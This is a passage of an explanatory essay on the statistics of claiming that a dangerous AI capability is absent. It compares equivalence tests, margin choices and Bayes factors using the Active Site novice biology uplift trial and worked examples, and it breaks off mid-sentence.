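# Showing that a dangerous AI capability is absent: equivalence tests and Bayes factors compared

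## What has to be shown before a capability can be called absent

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks, or can help a person do it. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and the results affect which safeguards they attach to it. Often the model fails every attempt, or people who had its help do no better than people without it. The company would then like to conclude that the model lacks the capability.

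A test that finds no sign of a capability is not enough to conclude that the capability is absent. Statisticians have two main tools for reaching that conclusion. In an equivalence test, the analyst names the smallest effect that would matter (the margin) and claims that the effect is negligible only if the data reject every effect that large or larger. A Bayes factor is a ratio that measures how much better the data are predicted by one hypothesis, here that the capability is absent, than by another, that it is present.

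Companies have to rule a danger out, which is a demanding standard because failing to find one in a study is not enough by itself. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons.

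### Why a non-significant result settles so little

Most researchers start with a significance test. The analyst assumes that there is no effect and calculates how often chance alone would produce data at least as far from "no effect" as the observed data. That frequency is the p-value, and by convention a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. A p-value above 5% means only that the data are unsurprising if there is no effect. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that such a p-value cannot be evidence that there is no effect, because the calculation assumes there is none.

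If the study is small enough, the same data may be just as unsurprising when there is a large effect. Power is the chance that a study of a given size will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. At 80% power, researchers miss a real effect of that size one time in five. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise projects that counted a replication as successful when both the original study and the repeat were non-significant, since researchers can get that outcome almost at will by using very few subjects. Anyone who would prefer to find no dangerous capability in an AI model could do the same by running a very small test.

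The main example in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is a trial of two treatments for bleeding varices. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates 20 percentage points apart. The paper also describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five gave a significant result. Together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value because most of the single trials had looked negative.

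The mistake is still routine thirty years later. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read 599 articles from ten journals and estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles discussing a non-significant finding treat it as the absence of an effect. Only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. The share of clear errors is probably lower, because the coding was strict and counted phrases like "the groups were similar" as mistakes, which some earlier surveys had not. But none of the 599 articles stated the smallest effect its authors would have cared about, and without that number no one can argue that an effect is negligible.

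### Three claims behind the words "no effect"

A researcher who reports "no effect" may mean any of the following:

- The effect is exactly zero.
- The effect is too small to matter.
- The study detected no effect.

Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, use an invented trial to distinguish between detecting no effect, showing that an effect is too small to matter, and showing that it is zero. Half of 664 patients with back pain take a meditation class and the other half wait. The two groups' improvement differs by about 2 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, with a p-value of 0.10, so the trial detects no effect. Patients typically notice a change only from about 9 millimetres, and the data exclude a difference that large in either direction, so the researchers can also conclude that the effect is too small to matter. They cannot conclude that it is exactly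 zero, because no statistical procedure can confirm that without measuring the whole population.

With fewer patients, the same 2-millimetre gap would not have ruled out a difference of 9 millimetres or more, and the researchers could have said only that they detected no difference. A reader cannot tell from the p-value alone whether the study ruled out a difference that large.

In what follows, the null hypothesis is that the capability is absent or negligible. It can state that the capability is exactly zero (a point null) or that it is somewhere below the margin (an interval null). For safety purposes, people usually care about the interval null, since no one would hold back a model for raising an attacker's chances by one part in a million. The point null is easier to handle mathematically, and some statisticians defend it for stronger reasons than convenience.

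The main error to avoid is declaring a capability absent or negligible when it is not. At the end of their note, Altman and Bland discussed public health and doubted that a lack of evidence justifies inaction. They called for studies that look for evidence against a suspected link, with effort proportional to the severity of the possible harm and the number of people exposed.

### Effects, intervals and Bayes factors

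Evidence about a capability comes mostly in two forms. In a controlled trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. The effect is the difference the model makes, and a convenient measure is the uplift ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. In the second form, the model attempts a task alone many times, and the tester counts its successes. There is no comparison group, so the effect is the model's true success rate, and a rate of zero means the capability is absent.

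Estimates from finite samples are inexact, so analysts report them with an interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. When a study has a null result, the interval shows which effects the data have not rejected. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, a later letter by Altman and Bland (2004), cites researchers who judged that removing children's adenoids is not effective against ear infections, even though their own interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

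The Bayes factor starts from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the effect has a given size. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so after 100 straight failures the likelihood of that success rate is about 37%. The probability that the rate is 1 in 100 is a different quantity, and calculating it also requires a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each effect size was before the data came in.

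A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well they predicted the data:

$$\text{BF}_{01} = \frac{\text{probability of the data under the null hypothesis}}{\text{probability of the data under the alternative}}$$

The alternative hypothesis, that the capability is present, covers many effect sizes, each with its own likelihood. The analyst averages these likelihoods, weighting them by a prior that states which effect sizes to expect if the capability is present. A Bayes factor above 1 favours the null hypothesis, and one near 1 means that the data barely distinguish between the hypotheses. Two experiments from a project that repeated cancer-biology studies show what this adds to a p-value. Both gave non-significant results in the original study and in the repeat. Pawel and colleagues calculated Bayes factors of 5 and 4.1 for one experiment, which is moderate evidence of absence. For the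 other, which had tiny samples, they got 1/1.1 and 1/1.8, which is next to no evidence in either direction.

The average depends on which effects the analyst expects. In an invented study of stress hormones in finches, Halsey compares the null hypothesis with a single stated effect, which is the simplest case of a Bayes factor. The same data favour the null hypothesis by 1.35 to 1 if the alternative is a modest effect and by 11 to 1 if it is a large one. A Bayes factor is the number by which a reader should multiply her prior odds, not the probability that the capability is absent. If she thought absence three times as likely as presence, a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of absence should bring her odds to six to one.

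### The Active Site trial

The best public data on whether chatbots help beginners in a biology laboratory come from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the non-profit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and randomly assigned 77 to use large language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

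The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which reagents to pick from the inventory. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance as completion of the core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. They counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not completing it.

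Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio, which Hong and colleagues call the risk ratio, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with models did 1.4 percentage points worse, with an interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. The p-value is 0.759.

Nine successes provide very little information, and the investigators had expected many more. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect. After the trial, they recalculated power using the internet group's actual success rate. It was about 36% if models double the odds of success and 73% if models triple them. Odds are successes per failure, so at this low base rate doubling them raises the success rate from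 6.6% to about 12%, an uplift ratio of roughly 1.9. A trial like this one would miss such an effect nearly two-thirds of the time.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks after the fact in a Bayesian model, which used a deliberately vague prior and allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimate that access to an AI model multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If one accepts the Bayesian model and its prior, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval.

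The figure 2.62 appears twice by coincidence. In the confidence interval, it is the upper limit on the uplift ratio for the whole core sequence, based on nine successes. In the credible interval, it is the upper limit for a hypothetical single task that nobody in the trial attempted, estimated from all five tasks that participants did attempt. The two central estimates fall on opposite sides of 1. When Hong and colleagues use the Bayesian model for the core sequence itself, they get 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the first 2.62 should be compared with 2.35.

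The trial supports the weakest of the three claims, that no effect was detected on the main outcome. The confidence interval extends to a 2.62-fold increase, so it supports the claim that any effect is too small to matter only if the margin is set at least that high. Hong and colleagues set no margin and say the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift. The core-sequence data therefore don't support their summary, that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, unless "substantially" means more than two and a half times.

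The rest of the trial provides mild evidence against an effect of exactly zero. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and the gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the investigators tracked. These results are secondary and exploratory, are not corrected for the number of comparisons, and would not establish an effect by themselves.

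Hindustan Times wrote that the models "provided no significant uplift". This is correct in the statistical sense of "significant", but readers could easily take the word in its everyday sense. Whether the result holds for newer models is a separate question. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice where a 2026 model gives correct advice.

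### Zero successes in 300 attempts

The trial has two groups, two unknown success rates and several outcomes, so an invented result is easier to use for comparing statistical methods. Suppose a tester gives a model a dangerous task 300 times and the model fails every time. Assume also that the attempts are independent and that each has the same unknown chance of success. The true success rate is then the only unknown.

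The true rate may be above zero even though the observed rate is zero. The likelihoods give a better idea of how well different true rates fit the 300 failures.

| True success rate | Chance of 0 successes in 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 300 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.2% |

A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts on average would almost never fail 300 times in a row, and one that succeeds once in 100 would rarely do so. But a rate of 1 in 10,000, at the top of the table, predicts 300 failures nearly as well as a rate of zero does. Further failures would count against smaller rates too, but no number of them could rule out every rate above zero. A single success would have refuted a rate of exactly zero.

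How much it matters that a test can miss a low success rate depends on what an attacker could do with that rate. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who makes 300 attempts will see no successes about three times out of four, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts should expect about ten.

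## The case for equivalence testing

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the success rate is at or above a margin, which the analyst chooses before collecting the data. The test only has to rule out rates that high, whereas no number of failed attempts can rule out every rate above zero.

Supporters of equivalence testing argue mainly that it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims absence, and that it caps the rate of false claims of absence whatever the true effect is.

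### The burden of proof

When a study is too small or careless to reject its null hypothesis, an ordinary significance test retains the assumption of no effect, whereas an equivalence test retains the hypothesis of a non-negligible effect. A company that wants to call a capability absent therefore has to collect enough data to reject that hypothesis. Failing to reject it does not show that the capability is present. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, says that an analyst in this position should conclude only that the study did not establish equivalence, and that a further study of the same products might still do so.

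Schuirmann worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, where drug manufacturers had to show that a generic reaches the bloodstream in about the same amount as the original. The idea of testing against a margin was older. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) traces it to a chapter of Erich Lehmann's 1959 textbook on hypothesis testing. In the 1970s Wilfred Westlake proposed judging drugs by whether a confidence interval for the difference lies inside agreed limits. International guidelines for clinical trials adopted fixed margins in 1998 and 2000, and Koobs and Koning report that the European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft rules keep them.

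Before Schuirmann's paper, many analysts used what he calls the power approach. They ran an ordinary significance test and declared two drugs equivalent if the result was non-significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. People still defend null results this way. Schuirmann shows that under this approach, drugs can pass in an imprecise study and fail in a more precise one with the same observed difference. In his example the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. If the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the observed difference) is 6, the drugs count as equivalent. If it is 2, they don't, because the study is precise enough to detect that the difference isn't zero. Under an equivalence test, the drugs fail with a standard error of 6, because the true difference could still be above 20, and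 pass with a standard error of 2, because it almost certainly isn't.

The power approach also does not reliably cap errors. Schuirmann calculated that its rate of wrongly declaring equivalence can reach 9.6% in a medium-sized study and approaches 20% in very large ones, although many of its users believed the rate was at most 5%. In an equivalence test at the 5% level, the rate is highest when the true effect is exactly at the margin, and even there it is at most 5%. A regulator can therefore rely on the cap without knowing the true effect, provided that the statistical model is right and the analyst chose the margin and the number of observations in advance.

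### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test, TOST, consists of two significance tests. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, illustrates it with a psychology experiment. An earlier study found that people made harsher moral judgments after looking at organic food. When other researchers repeated it with 184 people, the average judgment on a seven-point scale was 5.25 in the control group and 5.22 in the organic-food group. They set the equivalence margin at 0.384 points, using a rule based on what the original study could have detected.

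The hypothesis of a non-negligible effect has two parts here, since the difference could be too large in either direction:

- The true difference is −0.384 or lower.
- The true difference is 0.384 or higher.

The analyst tests each part separately by measuring how far the observed difference is from the limit, in standard errors:

$$t_L = \frac{\text{observed difference} + \text{margin}}{\text{standard error}} \qquad t_U = \frac{\text{observed difference} - \text{margin}}{\text{standard error}}$$

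The observed difference is 0.03 and its standard error is about 0.13, so the first statistic is 3.14 (p = 0.001) and the second is −2.69 (p = 0.004). The difference is therefore about three standard errors above the lower limit and nearly three below the upper one. Both p-values must be below 0.05 to claim equivalence, so it is enough to report the larger one. The researchers can reject every difference of 0.384 points or more in either direction.

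Using two tests at 5% each gives at most a 5% risk of falsely claiming equivalence, rather than 10%, because the true difference can lie beyond only one of the two limits. If it is at or beyond the upper limit, for example, the analyst makes a false claim only if the test against that limit goes wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The analyst can get the same result from a confidence interval. She calculates a 90% interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between the limits. She uses 90% because that leaves out 5% at each end, matching the two 5% tests. In the organic-food experiment, the interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.25, well inside the limits.

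### Why one side is usually enough

A generic drug can be harmful if too much or too little of it reaches the blood, but a dangerous AI capability normally matters in one direction only. If people with a model are less successful at making a pathogen than people without it, the model hasn't made anyone more dangerous. When a model attempts a task alone, a lower limit makes no sense, because a success rate can't be below zero.

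A tester can therefore drop the test against the lower limit and keep only the test against the upper limit. This is the one-sided margin test, known in medicine as a non-inferiority test. Lakens makes the same point about the organic-food experiment, where the original claim was about an effect in one direction.

The one-sided test guards equally well against effects that are too large, and it needs less data. To have 80% power with a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, TOST needs about 191 people in each group, according to Lakens' tables. The test against the upper limit alone needs about 138. (Power here means the chance of correctly claiming equivalence when the true effect is zero.)

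The lower limit can still be useful as a check on the study, though it doesn't test whether the model is dangerous. If people with the model did far worse than people without it, the testers would want to find out why before treating the result as reassuring.

### The optimal test

A known weakness of TOST is that it can be too cautious. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) describes it as biased and low in power. A test is biased in this sense if, for some true effects inside the margin, its chance of claiming equivalence is below the 5% allowed at the margin itself. In a small study, the 90% confidence interval may be wider than the range between the equivalence limits, so that even an observed difference of zero would not pass.

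Romano (2005), in *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses*, describes a test that avoids this. The analyst claims equivalence if the observed effect, ignoring its sign, is below a cutoff *C*. TOST can be put in the same form, with a cutoff equal to the margin minus 1.645 standard errors. In the optimal test, the analyst instead chooses *C* so that an effect exactly at the margin would produce an observed effect between −*C* and *C* in 5% of studies:

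$$\Phi\left(\frac{C-\Delta}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-C-\Delta}{\sigma}\right)=0.05$$

Here Δ is the margin, σ is the standard error, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the estimate is normally distributed with a known standard error, Romano proves that no test with the same cap on false claims has more power than this one against any effect inside the margin. The added power depends on how large the margin is relative to the standard error.

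| Margin, in standard errors | TOST cutoff | Optimal cutoff | Power of TOST if the effect is zero | Power of the optimal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.10 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 28% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 82% | 82% |

TOST and the optimal test differ when a study is too small to be of much use, but they are practically identical once it is large enough to have a good chance of success. An example in *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) follows this pattern. With groups of 40 and 26 people, the p-value is 0.054 from TOST and 0.013 from the optimal test, so only the optimal test supports a claim of equivalence. With groups of 100 and 260, the p-values are 0.0035 and 0.0033.

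Campbell and Gustafson recommend the optimal test for very small samples, while Lakens thinks the small gain in power doesn't justify the extra complexity. Schuirmann had a more basic objection to an early relative of the test, proposed by Walter Hauck and Sharon Anderson. If the p-value is 0.44 against the lower limit and 0.40 against the upper one, the study comes nowhere near excluding effects on either side. TOST gives the larger of the two, 0.44, as its p-value. Hauck and Anderson's method subtracts one from the other and gets 0.04, which counts as evidence of equivalence. Schuirmann replied that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that nobody should be able to claim equivalence from one.

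This objection doesn't show that the optimal test breaks its cap, which is exact in Romano's setting, though Hauck and Anderson's version could exceed it. But the additional claims come from studies that can't exclude a large effect in either direction when each direction is tested separately, so a safety regulator has good reason to refuse those claims. Most tests for dangerous capabilities avoid the problem because they need only the upper limit. For a count of successes, the ordinary one-sided test is already the most powerful available.

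### Zero successes in 300

In the previous section's invented example, a model fails a dangerous task 300 times out of 300. The analyst can calculate everything exactly for this result, without standard errors or normal distributions.

Suppose that the margin is a success rate of 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, each attempt fails with probability 0.99, and the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

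$$0.99^{300} = 0.049$$

If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of 300 failures in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 0.049. This is the p-value of the one-sided margin test, because no result could favour absence more than zero successes, and any higher success rate would make 300 failures less likely. Since the p-value is just below 0.05, the tester can claim at the 5% significance level that the success rate is below 1%.

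With a margin of 0.5%, the p-value is 0.995^300, or about 0.22. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average would fail all 300 attempts more than a fifth of the time, so the tester can't claim that the rate is below 0.5%.

Instead of trying one margin after another, one can calculate where the p-value crosses 0.05. The crossing point is the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate. For *n* attempts without a success, it is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*) to the power of *n* equals 0.05:

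$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 attempts this gives 0.99%. The tester rejects every success rate above that and none below it. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 1% for 300 attempts. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The success rate may be anywhere from zero to the bound of 0.99% or, with bad luck, somewhat higher. A reader of a safety report could easily mistake the bound for an estimate and conclude that the model "has a 0.99% chance of success".

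### How many attempts a claim needs

The same equation can be solved for the number of attempts. The tester needs enough attempts that a model exactly at the margin would have at most a 5% chance of failing all of them:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-\text{margin})}$$

A margin of 1% requires 299 clean attempts, so the invented tester passed by only one attempt. A margin of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a margin of 0.01% requires 29,956. Making the margin ten times smaller takes about ten times as many attempts.

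Equivalence testing removes the incentive to run small studies that significance tests create, and rewards larger ones instead. If a company makes only 50 attempts and the model fails them all, the upper bound on its success rate is still 5.8%, so the company can't claim a rate below 1%. Making enough attempts is manageable if a computer can run and score the task, but very hard in experiments with people. If all 77 participants who had access to models in the Active Site trial had failed, the upper bound on their success rate would still have been 3.8%.

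The formula gives the minimum number of attempts needed to claim absence, but running that many doesn't guarantee that a harmless model will pass. Suppose that the margin is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.1%. Although the true rate is only a tenth of the margin, the model has about a 74% chance of failing 300 times in a row, so in roughly one test out of four the tester could not claim absence. The chance is the same for a model with a true rate of 0.01% that faces 2,995 attempts and a margin of 0.1%.

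One way to increase power is to allow a few successes and make more attempts. All the plans in this table have a margin of 1% and a false-claim rate just under 5%.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

A capability can still count as negligible after the model has succeeded once. If the claim is that the success rate is below 1%, rather than exactly zero, then one success in 473 attempts is better evidence for it than no successes in 100. Whether to release the model is a separate question, and someone who would refuse to after seeing it complete a dangerous task once probably has a much smaller margin in mind.

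The tester has to choose the plan before starting. Suppose she intends to make 299 attempts, sees one success, and continues to 473, hoping not to see another. A model with a true success rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and would pass 7.6% of the time, although either plan alone would pass it less than 5% of the time. A tester can plan for several looks at the data, but each look then requires a stricter threshold.

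The 5% cap on the chance of a false claim applies to each test separately. If a company tests a model for five dangerous capabilities and all five are exactly at their margins, the chance of at least one false claim is about 23%, assuming the tests are independent.

### The Active Site trial as a margin test

Hong and colleagues set no margin, but their data still reject uplift ratios above 2.62, the upper end of their two-sided 95% confidence interval. Only the upper end matters for a claim about danger.

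A two-sided 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so comparing a margin with its upper end amounts to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. The trial's interval ends at 2.62, so the test rejects an uplift ratio of 3 but not a ratio of 2. The data are therefore good evidence that the mid-2025 models did not triple novices' chances of completing the core laboratory sequence, but they don't rule out a doubling.

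The more usual 5% test is a little less strict than the 2.5% test. With the trial's own interval method (Koopman's score method), the same counts give a 90% interval with an upper end of about 2.2. The p-value is about 0.014 against a ratio of 3 and about 0.07 against a ratio of 2, so the trial passes a margin of 3 and fails a margin of 2 at either level. The choice of level would matter for a margin of 2.5, which the trial passes at 5% but fails at 2.5%.

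The significance level also affects the result with 300 failures. Many statistical programs report a two-sided 95% interval by default, and its upper end for zero successes in 300 is 1.22%. A tester who used that figure could not claim a rate below 1%. Either level is valid, but a safety report should state whether it tested at 5% or 2.5%.

If 6.6% of people succeed both with and without models, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of rejecting a ratio of 2. That is nearly five times the size of the actual trial. Easier tasks would produce more successes and so a more precise estimate of the ratio, but they might be less like what an attacker has to do.

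### How probable is absence?

A common objection to equivalence tests is that they don't give the probability that a model is dangerous, which is what people deciding whether to release it want to know. An equivalence test limits how often the procedure goes wrong, and this limit can be very different from the probability that a particular claim is wrong.

Suppose that 100 models each attempt a task 300 times, and that testers, using a margin of 1%, claim the capability is absent from every model that never succeeds. Of the 100 models, 95 are dangerous, with a true success rate of 1%, and five have a rate of 0.1%. About five of the dangerous models will pass by luck, and about four of the other five will pass too. More than half of the claims of absence are then false, even though the error rate among the dangerous models is below 5%. If only five models were dangerous and the other 95 had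 the lower rate, well under 1% of the claims would be false, although the p-value for each model that never succeeded would still be 0.049.

Supporters of equivalence testing accept that it doesn't give the probability that a dangerous capability is absent. Harms and Lakens write that frequentist methods control errors in the long run and that researchers can't know whether the conclusion of any single study is one of those errors. Calculating the probability of absence requires knowing or assuming how common dangerous models are among those tested. Nobody has good figures on this for a new model, and the company, the regulator and outside critics may make very different assumptions. They can still all agree on the test's cap on errors, because a rule that lets through at most 5% of dangerous models does so whether such models are rare or common.

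This is a good reply when choosing a rule for a regulator to apply to many companies, some of which have a strong interest in optimistic assumptions. It is less good for someone deciding about one model, who can't avoid forming a view about how plausible the danger was beforehand. The p-value alone doesn't show how far the data should change that view. In the example, 300 failures have a probability of 4.9% for a dangerous model and 74% for a safer one, so a clean record is about 15 times as probable for the safer model. The p-value includes only the first of these probabilities. Campbell and Gustafson treat capping false claims and minimizing average loss under a prior as separate principles that lead to different methods. Lakens regards the two kinds of test as complementary and suggests reporting them side by side.

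## How the choice of margin decides the result

An equivalence test limits the rate of false claims only for the margin the analyst chose. A slightly different margin can reverse the verdict, so a claim of absence needs a good reason for its margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route text through their sub-networks. Five pairs count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the models' prediction error, and all ten do with a margin of 0.03. Similarly, the model that failed all 300 attempts passes the equivalence test with a margin of 1% but not with a margin of 0.5%.

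### Where margins come from

The most defensible margins start from the harm. Suppose that attackers could make 1,000 attempts at a task with a model, and that a regulator will accept at most a 10% chance of even one success. The margin then has to satisfy

$$(1-\text{margin})^{1000} = 0.9$$

which gives about 0.0105%, or one success in 9,500 attempts. A tester would need some 28,400 clean attempts to claim a rate below that, nearly a hundred times as many as in the invented example. Both of the regulator's inputs are guesses. If attackers can make only 100 attempts, the margin is ten times larger. But a critic can see which guess to dispute.

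Researchers can also derive a margin from an earlier measurement. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) tests whether cleaning up a body of text helps a question-answering system find the right passages. The cleaning had raised quality ratings by at least 0.18 on a scale spanning four points. If that gain carried over in full, retrieval accuracy would rise by 0.18/4, or 0.045, so the researchers registered 0.045 as their margin before the experiment. They used the low end of the measured gain because a larger margin would have made equivalence easier to claim. The gain may not carry over one for one, but readers can see that the margin assumes it does.

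In medicine, the margin often comes from a regulator. A generic drug conventionally has to deliver between 80% and 125% as much of the active substance as the original. For insulins, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points on HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2020) describes a trial of an inhaled insulin whose manufacturer had hoped to show that it was better than the comparison treatment. The trial failed to show this, and the manufacturer had set no margin for showing that the drug was about as good. The FDA's statistician applied the standard margin, and the drug passed because the upper limit of the interval was 0.3.

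A regulator may reject a margin that a manufacturer picks for itself. Two large trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran used a margin of 2 percentage points on the rate of strokes and embolisms, and the drug met it in both. An FDA advisory committee then judged the margin too generous. The FDA refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

AI has no equivalent of the insulin standard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes what the leading companies have promised to watch for. OpenAI's commitment refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic's to whether a model can "significantly help" someone deploy a weapon. Neither phrase can serve as a margin until someone attaches a number to it.

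Without a regulator or an estimate of the harm, researchers tend to use a conventional margin, usually 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists count as a small effect. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (Yuan An, 2026) used this margin to compare exam questions written by language models with official ones. An rejected a margin of 0.3 as too lenient and one of 0.1 because it "would require impractically large samples". For an unpaired comparison, a margin of 0.1 would have required about 1,700 questions in each set for 80% power, and the official question bank had only 1,071 of the right kind. This explains why An couldn't use the smaller margin, but it gives no reason to think that a difference of 0.15 standard deviations is harmless. A company that applied the same reasoning to a dangerous capability, and could run only 50 attempts, would end up with a margin of about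 6%.

### Margins in standard deviations

Campbell and Gustafson object on technical grounds to margins like An's. Lakens had suggested that researchers may set the margin as a multiple of the standard deviation they observe in their data. Campbell and Gustafson reply that a frequentist hypothesis must be a fixed statement about the world, true or false before anyone collects data, because the 5% cap refers to how often the test rejects that one statement. The observed standard deviation varies between samples, so a more scattered sample gives a wider margin and therefore a different hypothesis.

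This problem is smaller in larger studies. With 20 people in each of two groups, the observed standard deviation is typically off by about 11%, and so is the margin. With 1,000 in each group, the error is under 2%. An analyst can avoid the problem by using a test that allows for the error in the standard deviation, or by fixing the margin in raw units beforehand.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets its margin in raw units, at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale. The justification for that margin still rests partly on the data, since 3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. The paper also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. Smaller margins would have been more useful to a sceptic, since every comparison that passes at 3 points must also pass at 5 or 7.

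The convention has a worse defect for dangerous capabilities, because an effect that psychologists would call small could multiply the number of successful attackers several times if few people succeed without the model. When the outcome is success or failure, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the people without models completed the core laboratory sequence. At that rate, 0.2 standard deviations is 5 percentage points, which would raise the success rate to 11.6%, an uplift ratio of about 1.75. If only 1% succeed without the model, the ratio is 3, and if only 0.1% succeed, it is more than 7.

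### Ratios and absolute differences

A margin on the uplift ratio limits how many times more often people succeed with the model than without it, while an absolute margin limits how many percentage points the model adds to the success rate. When success is rare, the two can lead to opposite conclusions. The table compares a ratio margin of 5 with an absolute margin of 5 percentage points.

| Success rate without the model | Rate with the model at a ratio of 5 | Rate with the model at 5 points more | Uplift ratio at 5 points more |
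|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 51 |
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 6 |
| 6.6% | 33% | 11.6% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 100% | 25% | 1.25 |

The ratio margin is stricter than the absolute margin when fewer than 1.25% of people succeed without the model, and looser when more do.

The Active Site result falls within one of these margins but not the other. The 95% interval for the uplift ratio ended at 2.62, well below the margin of 5, but the interval for the difference ended at 6.9 percentage points, above the margin of 5 points. A company that had set the ratio margin could have reported that the models' effect was negligible, but with the absolute margin it would have had to call the same trial inconclusive.

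If nobody in either group had succeeded, the verdicts would have been reversed. The trial would have passed the absolute margin, because the upper bound on the success rate with models would have been 3.8%, so the models were unlikely to have added more than 3.8 points. It would have failed every ratio margin, however large, because the success rate without models could have been as low as zero. A tester can therefore make a trial more likely to pass an absolute margin by choosing a task that is too hard for everyone.

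The absolute difference between success rates is closer than the ratio to what people fear. If 1,000 people try to make a pathogen, the expected number of additional successes is 1,000 times the difference. A ratio of 5 means four additional successes if the base rate is 0.1% and 264 if it is 6.6%. But a laboratory exercise is a proxy for the real task, and its success rates may be very different from an attacker's. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure because it has no units and so allows comparisons between very different tasks. Using it as a margin requires assuming that a model would multiply an attacker's success rate by about the same factor as it multiplies success on the exercise. Even then, estimating the amount of harm requires an estimate of the attacker's base rate.

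The ratio also breaks down when no one succeeds without the model, because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. This makes sense if the true rate without the model is zero, as when a complete novice could never have done the task. An observed rate of zero in a small trial is much weaker evidence of a novel capability. If the models had made no difference and exactly one of Active Site's 153 participants had succeeded, there would have been about an even chance that this person was in the group with models, making the observed ratio infinite.

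### Detecting a ratio of 5 and ruling it out

Vaccaro and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, make the most detailed statistical recommendations for uplift studies. They argue that missing a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm, so that researchers should reverse some habits of behavioural science:

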